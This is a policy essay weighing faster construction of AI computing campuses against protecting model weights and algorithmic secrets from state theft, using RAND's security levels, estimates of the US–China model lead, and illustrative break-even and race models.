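# Building AI Campuses Fast or Securing Them Against State Theft

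## The choice between faster construction and protection against state theft

A company building a computing campus for advanced AI models can open it sooner with ordinary commercial protection, or later or at higher cost with protection against theft by a state. Either choice can help it stay ahead of rivals. Opening early gives its researchers more computing power sooner, and strong protection stops a foreign government from copying what they make with it. The choice is mainly up to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best available, though governments can influence it by paying for protection or requiring it.

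An AI campus is a group of data centre buildings on one site, together with their power supply and cooling. The largest draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor. The buildings hold racks of specialised chips, connected by a fast network, which developers use to train and run AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investment.

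### What a thief would take

The most valuable thing in an AI campus is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are stored in a computer file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compared the cost of making such a file with the cost of using it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are dated, but theft is attractive because running a model costs so much less than training one. A thief also escapes the developer's control and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

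Model weights can be stolen because a developer that serves customers must keep them loaded on machines that answer requests from the internet, and its researchers need to work with them too. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, bugged equipment and armed break-ins, and warned that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Thiergart said in May 2025 that copies of some weights were still on researchers' own laptops.

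Even so, model weights are easier to guard than an idea, mainly because frontier weights run to terabytes. Copying a two-terabyte file out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If hardware caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, it takes about six months, and the defenders have that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them useless and harmful to legitimate work. Developers can also put a restrictive interface between the weights and most staff, who need only the model's answers.

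None of this does much to protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models. A method that fits in two kilobytes of code would pass through the same one-megabit cap in under a fiftieth of a second, and an engineer can memorize it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel on these secrets, found them spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in a workshop for the study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

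Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately. Secret training methods don't, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply them to successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A campus that no state could enter might keep its weights safe while the methods for training the next model leaked from an office hundreds of miles away. Developers may reasonably choose different levels of protection for weights and methods.

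### RAND's five security levels

Most of the debate uses a scale that RAND drew up in 2024 after interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each security level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defined by the people, time and money devoted to a single operation.

| Level | Attack it aims to stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
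| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates and industrial spies; theft by insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

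The figures for SL3 describe an outside gang. An insider has far less money and skill but already holds a pass.

The most capable attacker on the scale is the equivalent of about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. They also start with spying infrastructure that their state has built over decades, so their total resources exceed that budget. Even $1 billion is small compared with what developers are spending on data centres.

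RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. A developer at SL4 therefore has a reasonable defence against routine state espionage, but it needs SL5 if it believes that its models are among some government's few highest-priority targets. No public data exist on whether they are, so this is a matter of judgement. "State-level security" below means SL5 unless the text names another level.

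Up to SL3, most of the work concerns software, access rights and staff. Security begins to conflict with construction speed at SL4, because developers can no longer trust software at the critical points and have to build the limits into hardware. This may change how they lay out a data centre. At SL5 the weights, except those in production use, sit on a network with no outside connection, under protection equivalent to what the American government requires for its most sensitive secrets. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

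The scale is weakest at the top, where the stakes are highest. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. A year later Sella Nevo, the scale's lead author, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against such an attack (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

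### Where developers stand today

Outsiders cannot look up a developer's security level. They have only a few estimates by informed people and a few statements by the companies, none of which is an audit.

Thiergart gave the most explicit estimate in a talk on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few very advanced ones might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works out how developers could reach the top level, so she has unusual contact with their security staff but also a reason to stress the shortfall. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated summary of another talk, also places most developers at SL2 to SL3.

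A later estimate is slightly higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated essay that discusses events of April 2026, rates frontier companies collectively as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It cites some SL4 measures that Anthropic described in February 2026, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting outgoing traffic. However, Anthropic enforced the traffic limit in the network, while SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. The essay also reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users gained use of an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor's access. It does not report that they took the model's weights, but the episode makes it harder to be confident in the SL3 rating.

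The companies' own statements suggest similar levels of security. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, describes alignment with RAND's SL2, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic claims strong protection against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate espionage teams. That claim corresponds roughly to SL3 and does not extend to states.

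Security varies too widely among developers for a single level to describe them all. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (June 2024) that security was far lower at the smaller AI companies than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. Still, no estimate cited here puts any developer at SL5, or even at a complete SL4. If these estimates are roughly right, a state that made stealing from one of these companies a top priority would probably succeed.

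### Three costs that the debate merges

When people say that security "slows AI down" or "costs too much", they may have any of three things in mind.

Money is the simplest issue. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers whole facilities, including chips and buildings, so we can infer little from it about how much more they would cost than an ordinary campus of the same size. With hundreds of billions of dollars in investment already announced, a premium of a few per cent would be unwelcome but affordable.

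Construction delay is the extra time before a campus can open because of security requirements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated and hardened facilities of the top level need specialised construction and accreditation, which can take years. A two-year task doesn't delay the opening if it starts early and runs alongside the wait for power or chips, but it delays the whole campus if it is added to the plan in the last month.

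Access limits, approvals and isolated networks slow daily research work, and this research friction lasts as long as the rules do. For algorithmic secrets at the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, on-site living quarters, and a rule that nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The last rule could slow research the most, because advances often come from combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart thought that the strict compartments usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. She added that government clearances take too long, that many key staff are not American citizens, and that hardly any leading engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre.

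Protecting weights alone should cause less friction, since a good interface lets many people use a model without touching the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect more strain on daily work when a developer tries to protect its secrets too. Their experts disagreed about whether high security is worth the burden. There was little dispute that the burden is heavy, and the experts who stressed it largely accepted that the security is needed.

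The burdens of security have different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately. More money can buy better shielding or a second supplier, but it does not make waiting for approvals pleasant for researchers. Starting early removes much of the construction delay but not the friction researchers face. Objections to on-site dormitories have no bearing on whether to build thicker walls.

### Build first, secure first, or prepare now

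The argument for speed is that developers should open campuses as early as they can, because each month of delay for security gives rivals time to catch up through their own work. The argument for security is that developers should be able to keep states out before extending their lead much further, because a lead gives them little advantage if rivals can steal it.

Harris rejected the first view when speaking to The Washington Times, calling the fear that "the Chinese will catch up" an illusion because American work was already "being stolen on a routine basis". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for security first in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He could accept the theft of GPT-4's weights, but he worried that companies were already working out the algorithmic secrets behind much stronger models while their defences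 would barely stop a novice using other people's hacking tools. On that view, secrets could be stolen while companies wait to improve security, and a secure campus in 2028 would not undo the loss.

People who worry about dangerous AI can take either side. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls SL3 appropriate for current models and advises even a safety-minded company not to adopt SL5 on its own, partly because it would face pressure from less careful competitors.

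An intermediate proposal is to prepare now and decide later. Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 without committing anyone to use them, and argues that this preparation does not in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force has turned this idea into a target. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. Developers could then put off most of the research friction until a model was worth a state's full effort to steal, and start early only on the slow items, such as facility construction and hardware procurement. But Thiergart and colleagues also hold that developers cannot add those items at short notice. A developer that wants the option in 2028 therefore has to allow for it in the campuses it is designing today.

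## How much of a lead stolen weights could erase

Designing a campus so that it can reach SL5 later costs money today, and a developer should pay only if a theft would hurt it badly. After a theft, the developer would still have its model, chips and staff, but it would lose some or all of its lead, which is the time a rival would need to match its best model independently. The loss depends on how long the lead is and how much of it would survive the theft (the residual lead).

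### The case for a total loss

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a theft would wipe out the lead. Producing a frontier model takes years of research and, he expected, investment that would eventually run into trillions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A thief would gain in a single operation what took the leader years to build, and both sides would then hold the same model, however far ahead the leader had been.

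If he is right, building faster does not protect a developer's lead from a rival who can steal its models. If a campus opens three months early, the developer gets a better model three months sooner, but the thief gets it at about the same time.

Aschenbrenner expected companies to object that security would slow them down too much. He replied that the United States would do better with 90 per cent of its speed than with an advantage that rivals instantly steal. The comparison makes security look better than it is, because it assumes that rivals take everything without the measures and nothing with them. Still, the 10 per cent slowdown he had in mind is fairly small, equal to 1.2 months of lost progress a year. A developer with a two-year lead would hardly notice, though one with a four-month lead would lose almost a third of it in the first year.

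Aschenbrenner doubted that American companies would stay slightly ahead after a theft by moving faster, since he thought China might build bigger clusters and take fewer precautions. Even if they did, he considered such a small lead nearly worthless. Developers could spend an extra six months making a very powerful model safe if they had a lead of one to two years, but not if they had only one to two months.

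### Secret methods

Aschenbrenner thought companies had to protect algorithmic secrets years before the weights. He estimated that better methods made computing power about three times as productive each year, so several years of unpublished methods would help a Chinese developer as much as a cluster ten or more times larger. He thought American restrictions on chip exports had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, and that American companies were leaking methods worth about as much.

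He also forecast that leading American developers, which had stopped publishing their advances, would pull years ahead unless their methods leaked. By 2026 they were only months ahead, according to the measurements below. The length of the lead doesn't show whether this is because methods leaked, or because Chinese developers found good methods themselves or learned from the outputs of American models.

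Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect such methods. They found 44 ways a method could leak, and defined five security levels for methods to complement RAND's five for weights. The main defence is to divide up knowledge. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of the people allowed in. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy on the staff can reach only one. Level 5 adds separate suppliers for different compartments, in addition to the heavy restrictions on staff described earlier.

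The study's example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. Anyone who stole this technique before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards, or sold it to a better-equipped developer. Methods lose their value when others discover them, which can take from weeks to years.

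Leaked methods reduce a developer's lead before anyone steals the weights, because a rival that knows the methods needs less time to match the model independently. A developer that secures only its weights may therefore be protecting a lead that has already shrunk.

### How long the lead is in 2026

Nearly all the public figures compare American models with Chinese ones, and most measure how long ago American developers had a model as good as China's best model today. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time Chinese developers will need to reach today's best American model. "Lead" here means the forward-looking gap. The two gaps would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate, but they differ when one country has just made a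 jump.

The most careful backward-looking measurement comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. It found V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier.

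DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which developers could not easily have prepared for. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 78. On competition mathematics problems, they scored 97 and 100.

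Those mathematics scores show how a test that has become too easy can hide a long delay. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. That figure calls for similar caution, because a percentage on a test can't be converted into a number of months.

Later Chinese models did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. Its score on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, as estimated by scaling01, fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it.

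The forward-looking estimates are longer. scaling01 projected when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The combined trend for all Chinese developers reached that level in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reached it in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. These projections are straight lines drawn through few data points. The Kimi score was preliminary, and the Mythos score was converted from Anthropic's own scale.

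| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025, looking backward | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, looking backward | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, looking backward | About 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, looking backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Chinese developers and Mythos Preview, looking forward | 8.6 to 11 |

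Analysts disagree about whether the gap is widening. CAISI's chart shows that it is. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency probably has a political agenda, and points to an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis on which the gap has stayed about the same. By July, scaling01 found China catching up on that index and only about three months behind. But scaling01 also objected that the index overweights short coding jobs and similar work, and therefore measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

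The gap also varies by skill. Shen's (2026) *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2. GLM-5.2 did better for its date. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of an American model from four months earlier, in February. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

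All of these figures compare models that developers have announced, but a thief inside a company's network could take a model before its announcement. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before it was announced, so the lead at risk is probably a little longer than outsiders can measure. Eight months seems a fair middle estimate of that lead, though the evidence could support anything from about four months to a year.

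That is well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner had in mind. If the lead is four months, a theft can erase at most four months.

The usual reply is that months matter more when progress is fast. scaling01 estimates that the length of programming tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, models with an eight-month lead can handle tasks four times as long. A short lead also leaves little room for caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

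I think the reply is right about the value of a month, but it doesn't help justify a long delay, because the months lost to security delays are just as valuable. Delaying five months to protect a four-month lead would lose more time than it protects, however valuable each month is.

### A copied model still needs chips

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A few machines can run a few copies, but serving millions of users or running thousands of automated workers takes an enormous number of chips. In an open contest, according to scaling01, it would matter whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older ones, because the chips determine how many copies it can run and how fast.

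Qian argues that China is short of advanced chips and memory. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace them. Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States because it could supply power to giant clusters more easily. Power may matter more if China's chip supply improves, but for now Qian's argument looks stronger.

A thief would need more to improve a stolen model than to run it. Developers now do much of their work after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Qian cites an estimate that this later work took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. The stolen file contains the results of that work but not the specialised data and practice tasks the thief would need to build a successor.

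A shortage of chips makes theft more attractive because a thief skips the huge computing job of training. A government that steals weights can also reserve its limited chips for a few purposes, such as hacking or weapons research, and leave the public with older models. The lead that remains after a theft therefore depends on the kind of competition. A developer could keep most of its commercial advantage while its government lost most of its advantage in intelligence work.

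### What rivals can get without stealing weights

Campus security, however good, cannot stop rivals from copying some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's outputs. They need only a customer's access to do this. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract abilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

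Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power, and offered distillation as one possible cause. But catching up may be easier than leading, and Chinese developers may have aimed their training at the abilities that popular benchmarks test.

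Released models pass on ability even more directly. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to download, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This figure compares open models with closed ones, whatever their country, so it doesn't measure how far China is behind the United States. A thief with no AI industry of its own can already download a model about four months behind the best, so stealing the best one would gain it about four months.

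The Chinese models in those measurements had already benefited from whatever distillation took place and were still months behind, so subtracting its effect from the measured lead would be a mistake. Stolen weights would give China what distillation had failed to pass on, including the abilities of models that their developer has not yet offered to customers. They would also make distillation work better, since full distillation, as scaling01 notes, requires access to the model and not just its answers.

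Distillation does weaken the case for delay in another way. If it becomes more effective, a developer's lead will shrink even if its campus is perfectly secure, so securing the campus will protect less of that lead. Developers can counter distillation by controlling customer accounts and monitoring how people use the model, neither of which needs to delay construction.

### Ageing weights and automated research

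Stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, while the leader goes on to build better models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model that was the best when it was stolen would be about 8 points behind after seven months, the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Released models also fall behind quickly. The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

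Stolen weights become outdated, which limits the damage from one theft if the developer finds and removes the intruders. Intruders who stay in the network can steal the next model too. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and this may help a thief build newer ones.

The greatest exception would be a model that can do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of such a model just before the leader uses it to speed up its own work. A rival that had been far behind could use copies of it to design a successor, and the American lead would vanish. The stolen weights would still become outdated, but that would hardly matter if the rival had already used them to help build a replacement.

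OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder. The value of a theft depends on how much better the leader's model is at this than the thief's own. If a model doubled the speed of research, a developer that kept it to itself for a year would make as much progress as it used to make in two, and an early theft could erase far more than eight months of its lead. But the thief would need chips to run the automated researchers and their experiments, and it might have a capable model of its own by then. scaling01 already places Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up experiments.

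For models without this ability, a theft saves less as time passes. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of how to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading, explains that once someone has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's framework, each actor weighs the value of the ability against the cost of acquiring it, so acquiring it becomes worthwhile for more actors as the cost falls. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost and delay the ability's spread, but they may not contain it permanently.

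This changes Aschenbrenner's point about sunk costs, because a theft saves the thief what it would cost to reproduce the model now, which may be much less than the leader paid. Suppose a model took $1 billion worth of computing to train, and the computing needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, as estimated earlier. A rival could match the model for $500 million after eight months and for $125 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The weights are therefore worth most to a thief on the day training ends. Each new model starts the process again, often at a higher price, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers therefore have the most reason to guard their newest weights, and can relax the protection of old ones if the lead is their only concern.

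### How long a delay is worth accepting

A simple calculation brings these points together. It is an original illustration with invented probabilities, not a published estimate.

Suppose that a developer leads by L months. Without strong security, a rival steals the weights with probability p0 and leaves the developer a residual lead of r months. If there is no theft, the developer keeps the whole lead. On average it can expect a lead of

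(1 − p0) × L + p0 × r

Strong security lowers the probability of theft to p1 but costs d months of lead. If the security works, the developer leads by L − d months. If the rival gets in anyway, the developer again has r months. Its expected lead is now

(1 − p1) × (L − d) + p1 × r

Security is worth the delay as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first. Setting them equal and solving for d gives the longest delay worth accepting:

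d = (p0 − p1) × (L − r) / (1 − p1)

The numerator is the average number of months of lead that security saves. Dividing it by 1 − p1 reflects the assumption that, if a theft succeeds anyway, the delay doesn't shorten the lead that remains. If the delay would shorten that lead too, the answer is the numerator alone, which is slightly smaller.

| Theft probability without strong security (p0) | With strong security (p1) | Lead in months (L) | Residual lead in months (r) | Longest delay in months (d) |
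|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 0 | 1.3 |

A developer with an eight-month lead that a theft would erase entirely should accept up to about three and a half months of delay for security. If its advantage in chips would preserve half the lead after a theft, the limit falls to 1.8 months. How well the security works matters just as much. In the last row, strong security barely reduces the chance of theft, and even six weeks of delay would be too long. That case is realistic, since Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights from a company despite an all-out private effort to protect them, if this was China's top priority. Getting the probability of theft into single digits would take something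 close to a government project.

The formula measures delay in months of lead, not months of construction. The two differ because a developer with several campuses can keep training at the others while one is late. If each month of construction delay shortens its lead by half a month, a limit of 3.6 months allows the campus to open about seven months late. Research friction counts towards the same limit, and it builds up more slowly but doesn't stop. At Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent, it would reach 3.6 months in three years.

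The formula covers only one theft. Intruders who remain in the network can steal each new model, while a single delay to secure the campus may protect several generations. Repeated theft would therefore justify a longer delay. The formula also leaves out sabotage by attackers who damage the training or alter the model.

The size of the lead also doesn't account for misuse by third parties. A criminal group or a small state with a stolen model might do great harm without threatening the developer's lead. Sytsma recommends using the time gained from controls to develop defences and to restrict the other things people need to turn an AI ability into a weapon. The extra time is useful for this regardless of who is ahead.

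Finally, the formula values every month of lead equally and leaves out everything else, such as revenue or safety. Without strong security, the developer with an eight-month lead and no residual lead has an even chance of keeping all eight months or none. With strong security and a delay of 3.6 months, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping about four and a half. Both choices average four months, so they are equal under the formula. A developer that needs a few months to make a dangerous model safe would choose strong security, and might accept a longer delay to get it.

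## Why competition discourages security that causes delay

The break-even calculation above included only one opponent, a foreign state that competes with the developer and might also steal from it. A real developer also competes with companies in its own country for customers, researchers and investment. Those companies don't steal from the developer, but they gain when it is delayed. A delay that makes sense against the foreign state can therefore still ruin the developer by putting it behind its domestic competitors.

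### The cost of slowing down alone

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage put this objection about as strongly as anyone has, then answered it. Writing in early 2025, he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If security halves the research speed of a company with a three-month lead, its competitor catches up in six months. Researchers who are annoyed enough by the restrictions can also take their knowledge to a nearby competitor. Brundage called such a burden "simply untenable" for a company, but added that most individual measures would be far less disruptive than adopting all of them at once.

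The company would feel the losses from delay immediately, while the theft it hopes to prevent may never happen. Even if it does, the public may not hear of it. Brundage noted that a secret breach can harm users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

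Even a widely known theft would do much of its harm to people outside the company. In his essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Sella Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting hidden flaws in an AI system for use in a war, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. He accepts that companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but thinks they would still spend less than society needs, because they bear only a fraction of the possible harm and a company that spends heavily when its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. IAPS also says that companies bear only part of the harm, and it includes harm to competitors in the part they don't bear.

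Suppose, as an illustration, that a theft would do $10 billion of harm, $2 billion of it to the developer. Strong security would cut the chance of theft from 30 to 5 per cent, but cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. On average, it would prevent $2.5 billion of harm, so it would be worthwhile for the country. But it would save the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances would refuse. Much of the lost business wouldn't be a loss to the country, since customers who leave one American developer can go to another.

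One remedy is to make security commercially worthwhile. IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres, partly so that companies can prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The standard would probably do more to protect customers' data than model weights. A bank that rents a model wants to keep its own records private, but it loses little if a foreign intelligence agency copies the model.

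### One secure developer among three

A developer that secures itself may also protect very little, because a thief can steal from someone else. The following example uses invented probabilities.

Suppose three developers hold equally good models and a state tries to steal from each, with an independent 30 per cent chance of success each time. The chance that all three attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so the state has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one model. Strong security would lower a developer's own risk to 5 per cent.

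| Developers with strong security | Chance of theft at each | Chance that the state gets a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 30%, 30% | 66% |
| One | 5%, 30%, 30% | 53% |
| Two | 5%, 5%, 30% | 37% |
| All three | 5%, 5%, 5% | 14% |

The first developer to adopt the security cuts its own risk of theft by five-sixths, but the state still gets an equally good model more than half the time. The last developer to adopt it lowers the state's chance of getting such a model by nearly twice as much as the first did. Security is therefore worth most to a developer whose competitors already have it, which is one reason a company might make its promises depend on theirs.

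The example probably overstates the benefit of one developer acting alone. Attackers who give up on that developer can turn to the other two. If that raised the risk at each of them to 35 per cent, the state would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the benefit would be lost. The risks may not be independent either, because AI companies share some of the same software, as Brundage pointed out. In the extreme case, where one flaw exposes all three developers or none, the state succeeds 30 per cent of the time whether or not one of them is secured.

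However, models are rarely equally good. A developer three months ahead of its domestic competitors protects that lead by securing its own model, even if the state steals all the others. A developer far ahead of its competitors would have a much stronger reason to secure its model even if they did not secure theirs.

### A rule at home and a rival abroad

A law that required the same protection from every American developer would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic rivals. All of their campuses would open late, and a researcher who disliked the restrictions would face the same ones at other American companies. Small developers would still suffer more because they have fewer customers to spread the fixed costs across.

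The law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, so if it delayed every American developer by three months, an eight-month lead would shrink to five even without any theft. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the law reduces theft. In the example above, it lowers the state's chance of success from 66 to 14 per cent. By the break-even formula, that would justify a delay of up to 4.8 months, given an eight-month lead and no residual lead. A law that achieved much less, or that applied to campuses a determined state could enter anyway, would shorten the lead over China with little gain in security.

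The loss might be smaller than three months, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to distil if American developers slowed down. Some writers also doubt that a rival state will keep racing regardless of what the leader does. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other chooses. The paper rejects that assumption and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

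This is a reasonable argument for negotiated restraint, but it does not apply well to security. An American developer that delays a campus to keep Chinese spies out has not offered to slow down, so China has no obvious reason to slow down in response. It might speed up, because it could no longer count on stealing technology it had failed to build.

### What the formal models assume

Researchers have built mathematical models of races in which taking precautions slows a competitor down. The precautions are usually meant to prevent accidents, so the models apply only partly to theft.

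In the simplest model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

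When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more competitors or dislike them more, and more care when capability matters more than corner-cutting. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, two teams choose full safety and disaster never happens. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

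In the same two-team race, disaster is more likely when the teams know more about their capabilities. The chance rises from zero to 33 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

The model contains no theft, but a small change puts it in. This variation is original and only illustrative. Suppose that s is the chance that the winner keeps its AI to itself, and that otherwise the loser steals a copy, which leaves each side with a payoff of v. Two teams that don't know their capabilities then choose

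s = μ × (1 − v) / (2 × e)

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams facing a disaster choose a safety level of one half. If they face theft, and a theft leaves each side with half the prize, they choose a security level of one quarter. The winner loses half as much from a theft as from a disaster, so it gains half as much from taking care. In this model at least, competition reduces security against theft more than it reduces safety against accidents. The difference disappears if a shared AI model is worthless to its owner (v = 0).

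*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar model to two states and adds luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If one state is ahead by 0.1, on a scale where full safety lowers performance by 1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 10, and 99 per cent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

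Much of the disagreement about delay stems from different estimates of this parameter. Someone who expects the first country with a certain kind of AI to dominate the rest will be less willing to accept even a month's delay than someone who expects several countries to hold comparable models for years.

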